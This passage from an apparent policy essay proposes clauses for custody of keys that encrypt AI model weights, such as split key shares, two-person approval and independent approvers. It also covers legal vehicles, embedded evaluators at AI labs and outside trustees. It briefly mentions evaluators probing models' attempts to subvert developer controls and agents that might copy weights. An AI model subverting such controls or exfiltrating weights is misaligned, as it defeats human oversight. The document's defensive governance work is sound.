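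> Clause 3 (shares). Rebuilding a key shall require at least three shares or components, each with a different holder. A person who has ever had access to one share or component may not have access to another from the same split.

The assessor would compare the developer's register of past and present holders with staff records and the access lists for the safes. If a facilities manager has a master key to all five safes, that person has access to all five shares, even if the register lists five other people.

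> Clause 4 (two people). Two people shall approve any act that (a) moves decrypted weights out of the protected systems beyond a set monthly total, or opens a debugging session on a machine that holds decrypted weights; (b) exports, restores or destroys a key-encrypting key; or (c) changes the release policy, the approved software, the approvers or the thresholds. An employee who requests the act, directly or through an AI agent, counts as one of the two. Loading an approved model onto an approved machine needs no approval.

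In the main test, one administrator attempts each of these acts alone. The assessor would also compare records from separate systems. If the HSM's log shows 14 key exports but the approval system shows 13 approvals, the developer has to explain the extra export.

> Clause 5 (independence). The two approvers shall have no manager in common below the chief executive, and neither may administer the approval system. No manager below the chief executive may oversee, directly or indirectly, enough holders to rebuild a key. The developer shall not penalise a refusal.

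The payment industry's rule on reporting lines covers only people who report directly to the same manager, so it could allow two engineers on different teams under one director. Clause 5 covers every level below the chief executive. Under it, no department could supply more than two holders for a 3-of-5 key, so the five holders would have to come from at least three departments.

An assessor would check the organisation chart as it stood on the date of each approval and ask what happened to people who refused requests. The assessor could also plant improper requests. If the approvers refused ten out of ten, that would be encouraging but not conclusive, because approvers who let through one improper request in four would still refuse all ten about 6 per cent of the time (0.75^10 ≈ 0.06). Thirty refusals out of thirty would be much stronger evidence, because even approvers who let through only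 one in ten would refuse all thirty only about 4 per cent of the time.

> Clause 6 (logs and tests). The developer shall log every act under clause 4 and every release of a data key, store the log where the people it records cannot alter it, and keep it for two years after retiring the key. Every year, the holders shall restore a key in a spare module from its shares, and an assessor shall attempt each act under clause 4 using only one person's credentials.

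The two-year period follows the Cyber Safety Review Board's advice to cloud providers after the Microsoft intrusion. The assessor would verify the signatures on the log, watch the restoration if possible, and check that the developer had fixed any problems from the previous year.

### Choosing a legal vehicle

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulation of advanced AI start mostly with broad principles, under close supervision, and add more specific rules over time. Specific rules are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles and give developers more certainty, but they adapt less well, can quickly become outdated and can encourage box-ticking.

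They place security controls "somewhere in the middle of the spectrum". Security depends on details that vary between systems, and experts don't yet know how well some AI-specific protections work. But national security experts already know a lot about sophisticated attackers, and regulators and standards bodies could draw on that knowledge.

This reasoning supports more detailed rules for keys than for the rest of weight security. Schuett and colleagues favour principles partly because they assume that AI risks are poorly understood and that many safety practices are new. These assumptions don't apply well to splitting a key, which banks have done for decades using mathematically proven methods, but they apply better to protecting weights inside an accelerator. A rule could therefore specify exactly who may hold key shares but state only the required outcome for accelerators.

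A rule-writer could put the clauses into force in four main ways.

| Vehicle | Who writes the details | Who holds the sanction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detailed standard on its own | A standards body, or a group such as the SL5 Task Force | Nobody, unless a law or contract cites the standard | Developers can ignore it |
| A law that states an outcome, with a standard cited beneath it | A standards body, with a regulator choosing which standard to recognise | The regulator, through fines or orders | It needs new legislation and a regulator with security expertise |
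| A procurement condition | The government buyer | The buyer, by refusing or ending a contract | It doesn't reach developers that don't sell to the government |
| A contract scheme like the card brands' | Companies that developers depend on, such as cloud providers | Those companies, through charges or loss of service | They may not want to punish a large customer |

A law that cites a standard looks like the best long-term choice. The law could require that no one acting alone be able to obtain a usable copy of covered weights or of a key that decrypts them. A developer that followed the standard would normally count as compliant, and one that used another method would have to prove that the method worked. The regulator could update the standard without asking the legislature to change the law.

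Such an outcome would also give auditors something to test. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and hire a third party to audit their compliance every year. If neither the law nor the framework has a rule on key custody, an auditor could confirm compliance without checking who holds the keys.

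Procurement would be quicker, because an agency could put the requirements in its next contract for AI services. But the agency would have little leverage if it needed the model more than the developer needed the contract.

A contract scheme is harder to copy. Visa can make processors follow its rules because they can't handle Visa payments without it. No company has the same power over every AI developer. Cloud providers come closest, but some developers run their own data centres, and the largest cloud providers also build models or invest in companies that do. A private enforcer can also withdraw, as Visa did when it ended its PIN compliance programme.

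### Who would assess developers

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment and compare it with on-site inspection of banks and nuclear plants. In the first pilot, in March 2026, one person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

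The evaluators' published remits don't include custody of weights or keys. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Under that programme, a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for models' attempts to subvert their developers' controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will study misaligned behaviour in a large training run, Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, and Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests.

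The consultancy Accenture will evaluate Anthropic's models, their alignment and their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). METR's first report under its new access covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, and that verification could extend to Anthropic's two-party rule for weights.

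Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with agent monitoring, agent permissions and alignment, and mention weight security as a later extension. These areas overlap somewhat, because an evaluator who tests an agent's permissions might find that the agent can copy weights. But that test wouldn't show that one employee has access to three shares.

The evaluators' terms of access are a more useful precedent than the scope of their work. Anthropic promised METR "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the six evaluators could publish without a company veto. Anthropic can still redact non-public information. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found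 most informative.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves Transluce's staff for the six-week pilot and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

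OpenAI's limit on publishing what employees say would be especially damaging in an assessment of key custody. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research explaining that it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Interviews are one of the main ways to discover that a custodian lets a colleague do both parts of a ceremony. If the company could block that finding by declining to confirm it, readers would learn only that something was missing.

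Redaction should be less of a problem for key custody than for research secrets. An assessor can report that one administrator, acting alone, tried to export a test key and failed, because knowing this wouldn't help a thief. If the attempt succeeded, the assessor could tell the regulator and the board immediately, and publish the result once the developer had fixed the fault.

Assessors of key custody would also need different skills. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be experts in what frontier models can do, and to hold no equity in the company. Someone checking the six clauses should likewise hold no equity in the developer, but would find experience with HSMs more useful than expertise in model capabilities. Payment assessors and staff from FIPS laboratories have that experience, and could join a team that already has access to the developer. Charnock and colleagues expect that some assessments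 will need several organisations.

They recommend continuous assessment with public reports at least every quarter, and list unannounced visits as an option. Such visits would help with a weakness of payment assessments, where custodians know when the assessor is coming. Anthropic notes that the field has no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to pay for their work. A regulator could charge the developer a fee and choose the assessor itself, so that the developer couldn't pick a lenient one.

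Existing assessment schemes for AI could overlook who controls the keys. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) scores the encryption of weights from 0 to 3, with the top score for end-to-end encryption and an HSM. A developer could earn that score even if one administrator had sole control of the HSM. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest relies mainly on sending requests to the model, with limited internal information, and would reveal little about who can open a safe that holds key material.

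### Objections to the clauses

Researchers may fear that approvals will slow them down. If a developer has 30 actions a week that need a second person, and each check takes 15 minutes, the checks would take 7.5 hours a week, about a fifth of one person's time. Waiting for approvers could take more time. If each request waited two hours for a response, the total wait would be 60 hours. A rota of approvers on duty would reduce the delay.

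The burden would be greater for researchers who often write new code that reads the weights directly, because clause 4 requires a colleague to review that code. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is much stricter. It bans interactive coding on the isolated systems that hold weights and requires developers to test all code before it runs there. These rules may be worthwhile against the most capable states, but imposing them on every covered model would be a heavy burden.

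A more serious concern is that compliance could create a false sense of safety. A developer could pass every test in the six clauses and still lose its weights to a remote attacker who exploits a flaw in approved software. The assessor should therefore state in the report which attacks the assessment didn't cover. The law should also let the regulator act against a developer that followed the standard but knew its protections were failing.

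Rules can also stay the same while hardware changes. Clauses 3 and 5 concern people, so a new accelerator wouldn't affect them. Clause 2 is more likely to become outdated because it names FIPS 140-3. The regulator could review it every two years and allow a developer to install an urgent security fix before the new firmware completes validation. Thiergart and colleagues point out that manufacturers take years to develop hardware security features, so requirements for better chips need a long lead time.

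Splitting keys creates a risk of losing them. If each share has an independent 5 per cent chance of loss in a year, the chance of losing at least three of five is

10 × 0.05^3 × 0.95^2 + 5 × 0.05^4 × 0.95 + 0.05^5 ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12 per cent. With three XOR components, all of them necessary, the chance of losing at least one is about 14 per cent. Real losses may not be independent, since a whole team might resign together. The annual restoration in clause 6 would reveal missing shares while enough remained to make a new set. The developer also loses the key only if its HSMs fail at the same time.

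Smaller developers would have trouble finding enough independent people. A 3-of-5 scheme needs five holders but no backup custodians, because it still works when two holders are away. But a company of 15 people may not have three departments. The regulator could let it use outside directors or a law firm as holders, which seems safer than letting one founder hold two shares. Many small companies would have no covered models and could ignore the clauses.

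The clauses can't stop three holders who agree to steal a key, and a foreign state might threaten or recruit several employees. Thiergart and colleagues propose rescreening weight custodians every 13 months and restricting what they can do after leaving. They would also require staff in sensitive roles to report foreign contacts and travel. But they call private vetting "inherently limited" and suggest that developers may need government help.

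Government help wouldn't protect the weights from the developer's own government. If a court or ministry lawfully orders a company to hand over its weights, the approvers may have to cooperate. Placing shares in several countries would make it harder to compel enough holders, but more governments could then compel one of them.

### Whether an outsider should hold a share

A developer could give one key share to a regulator or an independent trustee, such as a bank or law firm. The effect depends on whether restoring the key requires that share.

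An ordinary 3-of-5 scheme doesn't require any particular share, so the outsider can help but has no veto. To give the outsider a veto, the HSM can first split the key, K, into two XOR components:

K = R XOR S.

The outsider holds R, and the HSM splits S into five shares for employees, any three of whom can rebuild S. Restoring the key then takes three employees and the outsider. Even if all five employees colluded, they would learn nothing about K from their shares without R.

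This veto applies only to the backup, so the developer can keep running the model without the outsider's approval. A regulator that wanted to control exports would need to be one of the required approvers on the HSM. Controlling everyday use would require the regulator to approve model loads, which would be impractical.

The main argument for having an outside trustee hold a key share is that the trustee doesn't report to the developer's managers and has less reason to do the developer's employees a favour. The outside share could also help a successor or administrator recover the model if the company collapsed. When the developer destroys a key, the trustee can confirm that its own share was destroyed.

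However, an outside body that holds a key share becomes a target, and its security may be weaker than the developer's. A thief who stole its share of a 3-of-5 key would need only two employees' shares instead of three. In a security update, METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its system exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, and nobody has proposed METR as a key holder, but the incidents show that organisations working with AI developers attract attackers too.

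A required component carries more risk. If the outsider loses R, the backup is useless. A slow response could prolong an outage, and a government that controlled the outsider could withhold R to put pressure on the company. The outsider could split R among its own staff to reduce the risk of loss, but the company would still depend on the outsider's cooperation.

For most developers, an optional share with a trustee seems better, because it adds an independent holder without letting that holder block recovery. A required component might suit the most dangerous models, if the trustee can show in rehearsals that it responds within hours. In either case, the trustee shouldn't also be the assessor, because it would then be checking its own custody.
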